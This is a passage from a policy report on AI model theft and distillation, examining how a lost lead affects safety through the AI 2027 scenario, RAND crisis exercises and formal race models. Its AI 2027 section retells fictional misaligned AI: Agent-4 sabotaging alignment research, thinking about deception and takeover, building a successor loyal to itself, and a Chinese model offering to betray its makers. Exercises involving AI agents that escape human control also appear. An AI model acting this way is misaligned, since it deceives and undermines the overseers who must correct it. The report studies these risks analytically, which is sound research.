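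Fedasiuk thinks Washington overestimates the effect of distillation, and agrees with DeepSeek that R1 owed more to reinforcement learning than to copying. Moonshot also developed its own methods for running swarms of agents. On this view, stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without ending it. The autumn's events fit this fairly well, since Z.AI's flagship slipped while the company kept improving smaller models.

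Kimi K3 beat the newest American models at front-end coding, even though Moonshot had allegedly trained it partly on the outputs of one of them. A copier can therefore outdo the original on a narrow task by adding its own work. But K3 may not have matched Fable overall, so Kratsios could still be right that copies fall short of the original's full performance.

Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models can't show whether hardening worked. They barely changed between April and September, and November's warning of a nine-month gap was a forecast that combined the effects of the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation.

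Copying also had no visible effect on the pace of American releases. Neither Anthropic nor the three agencies proposed faster releases as a remedy. StepFun had allegedly copied three successive versions of GPT-5 by early 2026, so OpenAI was releasing models quickly before most of the year's accusations. Its clearest change of pace afterwards was to pause some training for safety reasons. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* describes the June directive as speeding up the military's use of AI rather than the development of AI.

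Faster releases would be a poor defense against distillation, because each better model that a developer sells to the public also gives copiers better outputs to train on. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Acceleration makes more sense against a thief who has an old set of weights and no access to the new one.

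### Why stolen weights would be different

A copier must keep distilling for as long as it wants new material, so the victim has many chances to interrupt it. Suppose that copying gives a rival one extra month of progress every quarter. Defenses that arrive after the first quarter and stop half of the copying would cut the rival's gain over the rest of the year from three months to a month and a half. If the rival had instead gained all four months at once by stealing a model, the same defenses would not reduce its gain. Hardening therefore looks more useful in the 2026 record than it would be after a single theft, when it can only protect the next model.

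A copier also needs a capable model of its own to train, and can imitate only the skills it asks about, whereas stolen weights include skills the developer has never offered to customers. We therefore cannot predict how a theft would change the gap from the fact that it stayed at six or seven months through a year of distillation.

Distillation is also easier to observe than the theft of a model, because every request passes through the victim's servers. This let Anthropic count the exchanges and link accounts to individual researchers. Victims have less reason to keep quiet about distillation, because it affects the whole industry and doesn't imply that any one company was careless.

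Punishment, on the other hand, would probably be more likely after a theft of weights. Breaking into a company to take its files is plainly a crime, so the government wouldn't need to distinguish it from legitimate research, and the loss would be much greater. But the administration would be just as worried about relations with Beijing, and in DeepSeek's case that worry held up a listing that administration officials had already approved.

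## The stolen model in the AI 2027 scenario and lost leads in crisis exercises

No leading developer is publicly known to have had its best model stolen, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional theft and follows the consequences month by month. China steals an American company's strongest model in February 2027, and eight months later the company has to decide whether it can risk taking a dangerous successor out of use. The scenario is useful because it gives the lead in months at most stages and shows how the characters argue from it. It is a forecast written as fiction, so it isn't evidence of what a real company or president would do.

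Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people for the AI 2027 scenario. Alexander rewrote the group's forecasts as a readable story. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario and that the group now wants to delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at every intellectual task) to 2040.

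The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes everything after 2026, including the theft, as much less well grounded than what comes before. A note added to its website in July 2025 pushed the median date for AI that outdoes the best human programmers back by a year and a half, but kept 2027 as a serious possibility.

### Hardening, failed sabotage and a new model

The victim is OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the world in AI. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026, when China has 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. Chinese intelligence expects only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, because the company will notice the theft and tighten its security. China can steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk OpenBrain becoming too hard to break into. It waits for Agent-2, which triples the speed at which OpenBrain improves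 its algorithms.

OpenBrain's security has reached SL3 on RAND's scale, which is enough to keep out the best criminal groups but not a determined state. The company's monitoring detects the theft, and the evidence clearly implicates a government. The president can therefore act without the argument over proof that complicated the OPM case.

The White House responds first by hardening OpenBrain's defences, adding military and intelligence staff to the company's security team to prevent another theft. They close most of the company's outside connections but leave the fast links between the data centres that train its models, because slowing those links would delay the research too much.

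The president also punishes China with cyberattacks meant to sabotage DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. China has already moved 40 percent of its AI computing power to a single site, cut it off from outside networks and divided it up internally. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. DeepCent works to run Agent-2 efficiently on its own mix of chips.

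In March, a month after the theft, OpenBrain has Agent-3, which programs better than any human. Nothing in the story suggests that OpenBrain sped up in response to the theft. It had been using each model to build the next for over a year, and Agent-3 comes from research that copies of Agent-2 were already doing. The theft adds to the feeling of an arms race without visibly changing the company's plans. Similarly, OpenAI's hurry in 2025 began before DeepSeek gave it a reason to rush.

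The hardening does affect safety. By May the government requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. The company sidelines or fires some employees, including foreigners, people with suspect politics, and AI safety sympathizers, who might leak. Later it puts its newest model, Agent-4, in charge of its cybersecurity, partly because it fears Chinese infiltration. Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggested that a developer can often use the same controls against thieves and its own models, but in *AI 2027* the fear of thieves helps lead OpenBrain to trust a model it should have been guarding against.

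### Why China steals only one model

By May OpenBrain has closed so many of its fast internet connections that copying Agent-3, a file of about 10 terabytes, would take more than three months. AI 2027 suggests that this would slow the company's progress only a little. It concedes that the measure would not guarantee protection against the largest operation China could mount, with a budget of a billion dollars and a thousand experts, but assumes that American intelligence would detect such an operation in advance.

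In an online discussion after publication, one author said that the choice to include only one theft could have gone either way. Besides the ease of hardening security, the author noted that China is only two or three months behind through 2027, so a second theft would gain it little for the extra trouble.

This reasoning holds only while the victim's lead is short. If copying a model takes three months and the thief is two months behind, the thief will have built an equally good model before the copy is complete. If the thief is six months behind, it will still gain a model three months ahead of its own. A victim that rebuilds a long lead therefore makes a second theft worthwhile.

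A commenter who had reviewed a draft of the scenario later guessed that China would probably have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well. The commenter had become less confident in limits on outgoing data because developers were getting more out of smaller models and it seemed possible to compress models further. A limit that holds back a 10-terabyte file for three months would let a one-terabyte version through in nine days, which would make theft worthwhile even to close a two-month gap. The commenter still considered a single theft plausible, partly because OpenBrain builds only three main models before its security becomes very good in December 2027.

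The commenter has the better argument, since AI 2027's case depends on the file staying large. A second theft, of Agent-4 in September, would have left OpenBrain with no lead when its safety team asked for a pause. But a thief also copies a model's flaws, so China would then have been running a model that was secretly working against its makers. The first theft gave China a fairly safe model, because Agent-2 was mostly aligned.

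### What a two-month lead contains

After the theft in February, DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips, and by August it is two months behind. If both had worked at steady speeds, it would be three months behind, having covered only three months of OpenBrain's work in six. A two-month gap makes sense if OpenBrain has been speeding up and the last two months account for half of its progress since the theft. DeepCent also has help from a spy who is still passing on research secrets.

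| Date in the story | OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About 6 months |
| February 2027, just after the theft | Close to none (implied) |
| August to October 2027 | 2 months |
| November 2027, race ending | 3 months |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | None |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | Small (no figure in months) |

Two months allows a lot of progress because AI is doing most of the research by then. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 10 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one month as it would have in ten months without AI. They assume that better algorithms account for about half of all progress and more computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast.

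OpenBrain's research moves at 10 times the old pace in June and 25 times in August, so two months at those speeds bring 20 to 50 months of progress at the old pace. DeepCent's two-month lag is therefore a much larger gap in ability than it would once have been, and American defence officials have begun to ask whether a six-month lead would be enough to leave an opponent defenceless.

A two-month lead gives safety researchers only two months to work, and people need several days to verify what Agent-3 does in one. As AI speeds up research, a lead of the same length means a larger gap in ability but gives the leader no more time for testing. Defense One (2026) quoted the congressman Michael McCaul in July as putting China three to five months behind, which he considered "not very long". In AI 2027, the lead that summer is six months. Either lead would allow a developer a fair amount of testing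 at the pace of 2025, but much less at the pace AI 2027 describes for late 2027.

### The vote

In September OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research into its own alignment. Adding random noise to the model makes it better at some of this work, as if it had been doing the work badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, including during unrelated tasks. The safety team wants to stop using it, go back to Agent-3 and design a more transparent successor. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is "just two months behind".

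A whistleblower gives the team's memo to the press in October, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company executives to oversee OpenBrain. The committee hears the same two arguments. In one ending it votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down. Both endings start from the same evidence and the same two-month lead, and two changed votes are enough to reverse the result. AI 2027 clearly treats a short lead as something that pushes a developer towards racing, but not as decisive.

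A two-month lead leaves room for an investigation of a few weeks, so the opponents of slowing down also go too far when they say that it would sacrifice the lead. In the slowdown ending, the researchers need less than a month to catch Agent-4 lying. They question several isolated copies of it, which contradict one another because they can't coordinate their answers. Replacing Agent-4 slows research much more than investigating it does. Its successor, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that people can read, but it speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4. A committee could reasonably have approved the investigation first and decided about a replacement once it knew the result.

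The February theft matters most at this point. In the slowdown ending, the change of course uses up OpenBrain's lead of about two months by December. If OpenBrain had still been six months ahead, as it was before the theft, the same decision would have left it about four months ahead, and opponents of the decision would have lost their best argument. The comparison is rough, because nobody can say how the gap would have developed without the theft. But it suggests that the theft of a model could do the most damage to safety long after that model is out of date, by taking away time the victim needs to deal with a problem in a different model.

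### How the lead enters each ending

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes a few quick changes until the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. By November DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and China's leader, who fears both American power and misaligned AI, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" A month earlier, the advocates of racing had argued that the lead was too short to risk, but now they treat its growth as a reason to keep going. The president agrees, and in 2030 the AI systems kill nearly all of humanity.

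In the slowdown ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the president regains the lead by getting OpenBrain more computing power. He uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150.

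This kind of acceleration is less dangerous because OpenBrain gets more chips instead of doing less testing. A real government could try something similar after a theft without needing anything from the thief, but the move would have other drawbacks. In the scenario, the merger gives enormous power to a few executives and officials, and some of them start to fantasize about taking over the world.

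The pressure to hurry also returns. In April 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-4, a superintelligent model that its researchers can no longer follow. Some of them beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. Superintelligence arrives only about four months later than in the race ending. People stay in control because OpenBrain's new training methods happen to have worked.

China is in a worse position. DeepCent suspects its model is misaligned too, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it tries a quick fix, which fails. Its next model secretly offers to betray China in a deal with Safer-4. As OpenBrain pulls ahead, Beijing also considers going to war to stop it. A victim that rebuilds its lead after a theft therefore puts the thief under pressure to race, and in this story the thief responds by taking more risks.

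The endings can't show whether racing or slowing down would be better in reality. The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what they found most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave people in control, so its relative success was one of their premises. They think slowing down is the better choice, but they don't recommend either ending as a plan.

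### If the president had not retaliated

If the president had shown restraint in February 2027 and only hardened OpenBrain's defences, DeepCent would have been spared no losses, since the cyberattacks failed anyway. Agent-3 would still have appeared in March, and DeepCent would still have had half of OpenBrain's computing power. The main difference would have been less tension over Taiwan. Restraint would probably not have produced a treaty, because the administration preferred to extend its lead and turned down China's approaches in August for that reason.

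In the story, retaliation also does little to deter a second theft. In August the more cautious Chinese officials suggest trying again to steal the weights, perhaps by getting people into a data centre, while the hawks want to act against Taiwan. Better security makes another theft difficult, but it also leaves China with fewer choices short of war.

Restraint looks good in AI 2027 largely because the authors decided the attacks would fail. One author said in the later discussion that the group had assumed the two countries' sabotage would roughly cancel out, but was quite unsure of this assumption. In the slowdown ending, American cyberattacks do eventually slow China's progress by 40 percent.

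Successful sabotage in February could have sped up the victim's recovery, according to the formula for regaining a lead. If sabotage slowed the thief by 40 percent, from 0.5 to 0.3 of the victim's normal pace, the victim would regain a six-month lead in 6 / (1 − 0.3), or about 8.6 months, instead of 12. But if China also slowed the victim by 40 percent, the paces would be 0.6 and 0.3, and recovery would take 6 / (0.6 − 0.3) = 20 months. Equally effective sabotage by both sides therefore delays the victim's recovery, although it gives everyone more time for safety work.

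The administration has more success with chips. In August it tightens export controls, and AI 2027 predicts that this will widen the gap. That fits the earlier argument that cutting the thief's chip supply is the most useful penalty, but AI 2027 again assumes the result, and its president waits six months before tightening the controls.

The president in *AI 2027* authorizes an attack within weeks, while the Obama administration took much longer to weigh its options after the OPM theft. A real president might well hold back, but that would hardly change the rest of the story.

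### Officials facing a rival's sudden advance

Unlike a story, an exercise can bring out choices its designers did not expect. RAND's Day After AGI series is built on this idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which is funded by RAND's own income and philanthropic gifts, has run hundreds of simulations with policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. Girven, writing for the center in October 2025, said the aim was to bring structured feedback to a field of policy that is still largely speculative.

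The participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, staff present possible responses, and the group recommends one. None of the exercises described here used a theft as its trigger, so they can show how people reason about a lost or threatened lead, but not how they would treat a thief.

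The exercise closest to a theft is Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on it after six runs. Participants first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company believed it had already reached AGI and wanted direct help from the government.

Participants spent much of the discussion on how to speed up American development. They often recommended investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some saw a chance to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures add resources and need not reduce testing. But participants who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

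Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's AI progress or speed up America's. Those who cared more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Truman's advisers had split in a similar way over the hydrogen bomb. A theft would probably not settle the disagreement, because it would show that China was close behind but not how much being first matters.

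The participants in Two Moonshots had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company's claim was true. After a theft, the victim's own test results would remove much of that doubt, so officials might act faster than the participants did. The exercise also began with a Chinese plan rather than a Chinese success, and the United States was still ahead when it ended. People who had just lost their lead might be more willing to take risks.

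In a second RAND exercise, Robot Insurgency, officials faced a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that, over four runs, participants wanted very different and incompatible measures depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They therefore prioritized identifying the attacker quickly and having a detailed plan before the crisis began.

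*AI 2027* makes the thief's identity obvious, but a real victim might not know for weeks whether a state, a criminal group, an employee or one of its own models had copied the weights. The victim could still harden its systems in the meantime, but accelerating its own AI development would be a much more doubtful response, because the thief might be a criminal who wants to sell the file and isn't competing to build the next model.

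These findings come from a few runs of each scenario, with no comparison group. Participants discussed recommendations without having to carry them out, and they had to choose among options the staff presented. The exercises can show which considerations people raise and where they disagree, but not how likely a real committee would be to choose any option.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. The crisis was about misuse of AI, and an equally capable open-weight model from a rival took away much of the officials' leverage. Governments would be in the same position if a thief published stolen weights, because pressuring the original developer does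 nothing about copies that anyone can download.

Members of two U.S. House committees took part in an exercise with a more active opponent on July 21, 2026. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, they played Washington against an AI agent that the think tank had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario concerned cyberattacks and began in the summer of 2027. Unlike a written scenario, an AI agent can respond to what the players do. But this one was trained on past operations, and Beijing is not known to have ever stolen a leading model, so the agent is a poor guide to how Beijing would behave after such a theft.

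Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game that simulates several years of the AI race rather than a single crisis, with players making decisions for governments and technology companies. The game's organizers reviewed 43 games played over four years and repeatedly saw races destabilize relations between players, international agreements come under strain, and cybersecurity play a critical part in who could develop what. The review relied on the impressions of the people who ran the games, so it can't show how much a stolen model would change players' willingness to cut safety work.

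## How a smaller lead lowers safety in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race model

Unlike crisis exercises, a formal model can put a number on how much a lost lead would reduce safety, if one accepts its assumptions. Most later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published through Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper analyzes how careful rival teams would be if each wanted to build the first very powerful AI and could get there sooner by skipping precautions.

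### The rules of the race

Each team starts with a level of capability, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions make no difference because those teams never build an AI.

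| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and avoids disaster | 1 |
| A rival wins and avoids disaster | 1 − *e* |
| Anyone causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the model, a team that takes full precautions gives up one unit of capability, and a team that takes partial precautions gives up proportionally less. A leader that is 0.6 units ahead could therefore take 60 percent of full precautions and still tie with a rival that took none.

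### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*. The rival then expects a payoff of about *s* − *D*, because that is the chance its AI works. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the rival to overtake. It can raise *s* until the rival's two payoffs are equal:

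*s* − *D* = (1 − *e*)*s*

*s* = *D* / *e*

Safety can't exceed 1, so the full result is *s* = min(1, *D*/*e*). Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate it in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*.

When enmity is 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. The leader can be safer than that when enmity is lower, because the rival would then rather lose to a careful leader than win with a reckless AI.

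### A theft in the model

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss theft, so this application of their model is this report's own, and the numbers are illustrative. Suppose enmity is 0.8 and a theft cuts the victim's lead from 0.6 to 0.2.

| | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| After the theft | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
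| After the theft, with more anger | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 80% |

The victim knows as much about safety after the theft as before it. It takes fewer precautions only because the thief could now overtake it if it were more careful.

Anger adds much less risk than the lost lead does. If enmity rose from 0.8 to 1 without a theft, the risk would go from 25 to 40 percent. After the theft, the same increase in enmity adds only 5 percentage points, because the victim has little safety left to give up.

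Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the rival's. The victim's anger therefore doesn't change its own safety unless that anger also makes the thief more hostile, which retaliation might well do. Punishment raises safety in this model only if it increases the victim's lead by a larger proportion than it increases the thief's enmity. If enmity rises by a quarter, from 0.8 to 1, a lead of 0.2 has to grow to more than 0.25. A cut in the thief's chip supply could plausibly achieve that, but criminal charges that slow nobody's research could not. The model doesn't account for any later thefts the charges might deter.

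The two ways of accelerating have opposite effects on safety. A victim that adds chips and staff increases its capability and therefore its lead, and if the lead returns to 0.4, its safety rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Cutting safety work lets the victim stay in front with the lead it has left, but it lowers safety and doesn't restore any of the lost lead.

The theft also lowers the thief's expected payoff, from 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, because the victim is now likely to cause a disaster that harms both. To gain from stealing, the thief would have to end up more than 0.12 ahead of the victim. States that steal anyway may expect to overtake the victim, may think a disaster is much less likely than this, or may want the stolen model for something other than the race.

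If the teams felt less enmity, the same lead would produce more safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova and colleagues propose that developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, so that the losers are less badly off. By their formula, if the winner gives away half and the teams' enmity towards the causes it funds is only 0.2, an enmity of 0.8 between the teams falls to an effective 0.44. After the theft in the example, the victim's safety would then be 0.45 instead of 0.25. But it would be hard to get a state that has just stolen a model to join the scheme and believe that the victim would honour it.

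### What each side knows

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more. They assume that chance sets each team's capability somewhere between zero and a maximum, and that a higher maximum makes capability matter more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these average risks for two teams with an enmity of 0.8:

| What each team knows | Maximum capability of 1 | Maximum capability of 2 |
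|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 38% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 27% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 35% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race, so it has less reason to try. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if that capability is low. When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, in which each team cuts safety further than the other to get ahead.

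A thief can learn the leader's capabilities by testing the stolen model, and a victim that discovers the theft knows that the thief has at least that model. Both then know that they are close in capability, which is the most dangerous position when capabilities are public.

Now suppose the theft goes undetected. The lead has fallen to 0.2, but the victim still believes it is 0.6 and keeps its safety at 0.75. The thief can then win by choosing a safety level just under 0.55, which makes the risk of disaster about 45 percent. If the victim detects the theft in time, it cuts its own safety to 0.25 and wins. This raises its expected payoff from 0.11 to 0.25, but it also raises the risk of disaster to 75 percent. That is a problem for hardening, which is partly meant to detect thefts. However, the model leaves out that a victim that detects one theft can also prevent the next.

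### More competitors

When capabilities are public, only the gap between the two best teams matters, and it tends to shrink as more teams join. On average, the gap is a third of the maximum capability with two teams and a sixth with five. With an enmity of 0.8 and a maximum capability of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 59 to 79 percent. More teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

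The effect of a theft therefore depends on how close other developers already were to the leader. If another developer had been only 0.2 behind before the theft, the leader's safety would already have been 0.25, and a thief that drew level with that developer would not have changed it. A thief that publishes the weights could do more harm by bringing in competitors that had no chance before.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that more competitors mean more danger, using a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms are competing. Interviewed for the UChicago News article *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda recommended limiting the number of competitors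 and then supporting them, so that they can invest in both safety and capability. Adding chips is therefore a safer response to a theft when few developers are racing than when many are.

### Races that the better team can lose

In the original model the higher score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. A team's chance of winning now depends on how far ahead its score is, and on a number *m* that they call decisiveness:

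chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

At *m* = 5, a team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 73 percent of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the result becomes the original *D*/*e*. The author solved their equations for the theft example, again with an enmity of 0.8:

| Leader's lead in capability | Risk if the higher score always wins | Risk if *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25% | 27% |
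| 0.2 | 75% | 47% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |

The theft still raises the risk, but by 20 percentage points instead of 50. Cutting safety now improves a team's chance of winning only somewhat, so neither team cuts as much. When the two teams are level, each chooses a safety of 2/(*m* × *e*), which is 0.5 here. If *m* × *e* is 2 or less, both choose complete safety even when they are level.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. A race to build a larger model of a familiar type would then be more decisive than a race to find a new method. They admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

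Decisiveness also affects whether the race is safer when teams know each other's capability. In one simulation with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because weak teams learn that they are too far behind for a gamble to be worthwhile. A theft that reveals a strong leader could therefore discourage a distant laggard from gambling, provided it doesn't also bring the laggard close to the leader.

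Their example of a race publicly revealed to be close is Sputnik. The Soviet launch in October 1957 surprised the US government, which sped up its own delayed satellite programme. One American launch failed in December, and another succeeded about two months later. The case shows a government speeding up after it learns that a rival is level or ahead, but a failed launch isn't the kind of shared disaster the model describes.

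Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster. This suits a theft better than the original rule, because a thief can run a dangerous model whether or not it wins the race. Each side then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.8 and nobody knows anyone's capability, each side chooses up to 40 percent less safety than it would if only the winner's precautions mattered.

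### When catching up makes a rival more careful

Closing a gap doesn't always raise the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state with only basic knowledge has no weaker version, so it must either wait or risk deploying the only one it can build.

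In one of their worked cases, a developer that deploys its most powerful version runs an 11 percent chance of disaster each time, compared with 1 percent for a version one step below it. Once a laggard catches up, the version that used to be its best is one step below its new best, so it can get the same performance at 1 percent risk instead of 11. If it was desperate enough to take the 11 percent risk while it was behind, catching up makes everyone safer.

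This requires a laggard that is both hostile and fairly capable. According to the public summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a less hostile or less capable laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so closing the gap creates a new danger.

The result differs from Armstrong's because the laggard can now do harm. In the original model, the leader always wins, so a reckless rival pressures the leader into cutting safety but never deploys anything itself.

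Whether a theft would have the reassuring effect depends on what the thief took. Stafford and colleagues assume that a laggard catches up by learning, and that a disaster becomes more likely as a state's deployed capability approaches the limit of its knowledge. Stealing the victim's research secrets would add to the thief's knowledge, but stealing only the weights would add capability without understanding, which makes a disaster more likely on their assumptions. However, a stolen model keeps any safety training the victim gave it until the thief removes it.

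Stafford and colleagues briefly consider a world in which great powers can no longer keep secrets from each other. They expect two hostile powers at the same level to take less risk than they would if one were behind. But leaks would also make weak laggards capable, which could greatly increase the risk, and a state with a temporary advantage would have a reason to use it quickly.

A theft could also undermine a deal to prevent a race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied deals in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A theft narrows the gap, and it may also give the thief something the leader could have offered in exchange.

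*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about laggards. In the experiment, people raced in pairs for money. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but increased the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The results supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses. Players took no fewer risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 percent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

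In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. In the fullest version of the analysis, when both players had just played safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was only just statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers left out what each player had done in the first round. The opponent's behaviour was a more reliable predictor. After one player made an unsafe move, the odds that the other would do the same rose by more than 80 percent. A victim might therefore react more strongly to seeing the thief act unsafely than to losing the lead. But the setbacks in this experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so people might behave differently when a disaster would hit both sides.

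### When a disaster is worse than losing

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is worse than a rival's victory by at most the value of winning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow it to be many times worse. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins causes a disaster 15 percent of the time. A state that pauses creates no risk of disaster but gives up some speed, though it can still win by luck.

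Roussel and colleagues find that the incentive to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level, as in the original model. But a mutual pause can also be stable when they are nearly level, and their formulas show how a theft could make one possible. Suppose the winner takes everything, luck plays a small part, and each state thinks a disaster is 2.5 times as bad as a safe victory is good. With a lead of 0.2, the leader does best to pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard does best to race. The laggard wins about 38 percent of the time, so the risk of disaster is about 6 percent.

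If a theft leaves the two states level, each does best by copying the other. It is stable for both to pause, which carries no risk, or for both to race, which carries a 15 percent risk. The theft could therefore remove the danger or more than double it, depending on whether each state trusts the other to pause, and the theft itself makes that trust harder to build.

### What the model leaves out

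The original race has one winner and ends as soon as that team builds its AI. But real developers release comparable AI models within months of each other, and a thief that falls behind again still has the stolen model. Roussel and colleagues also list ending the race with one winner as a limit of their model, since a state that loses might still build a dangerous AI.

The race also has only one round, so a victim can't cut its testing for a few months and restore it later, or slow down because its rival has done so. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that when the game continues over time, two firms that are level can sometimes hold each other to a safe pace. But repetition doesn't guarantee this. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race with many rounds and a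 very large prize. If skipping precautions doubles a team's speed, careful development wins out only when the risk of a setback from skipping them is above 83 percent. Between 50 and 83 percent, everyone would be better off with careful development, but careless teams tend to take over. Careful teams can sometimes prevent this by slowing careless ones down, though this also slows them somewhat. When the risk is below 50 percent, slowing careless teams down can hold back useful work.

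Because the model has only one round, the thief also can't steal again. The victim's lead is fixed before anyone chooses a safety level, so hardening has no value in the model, however likely another theft might be in reality.

Finally, every precaution in the model slows development. Some real precautions don't, or they have other benefits that make up for the lost speed, like the controls that OpenAI introduced in 2026 to contain its own agents, many of which also make theft harder. Suppose the first 0.3 of safety didn't reduce speed. The thief would then gain nothing by going below 0.3, and a victim with a lead of 0.2 could keep its safety at 0.5 without falling behind. The theft would leave a 50 percent risk of disaster instead of 75 percent.

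## How many months of safety work a race removes and what pacing would save

The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman doesn't measure time in months or years, so it can't show how much time for safety work a race takes away. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main example, three competing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. If a rule holds all three to the same slower pace, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 6 percent.

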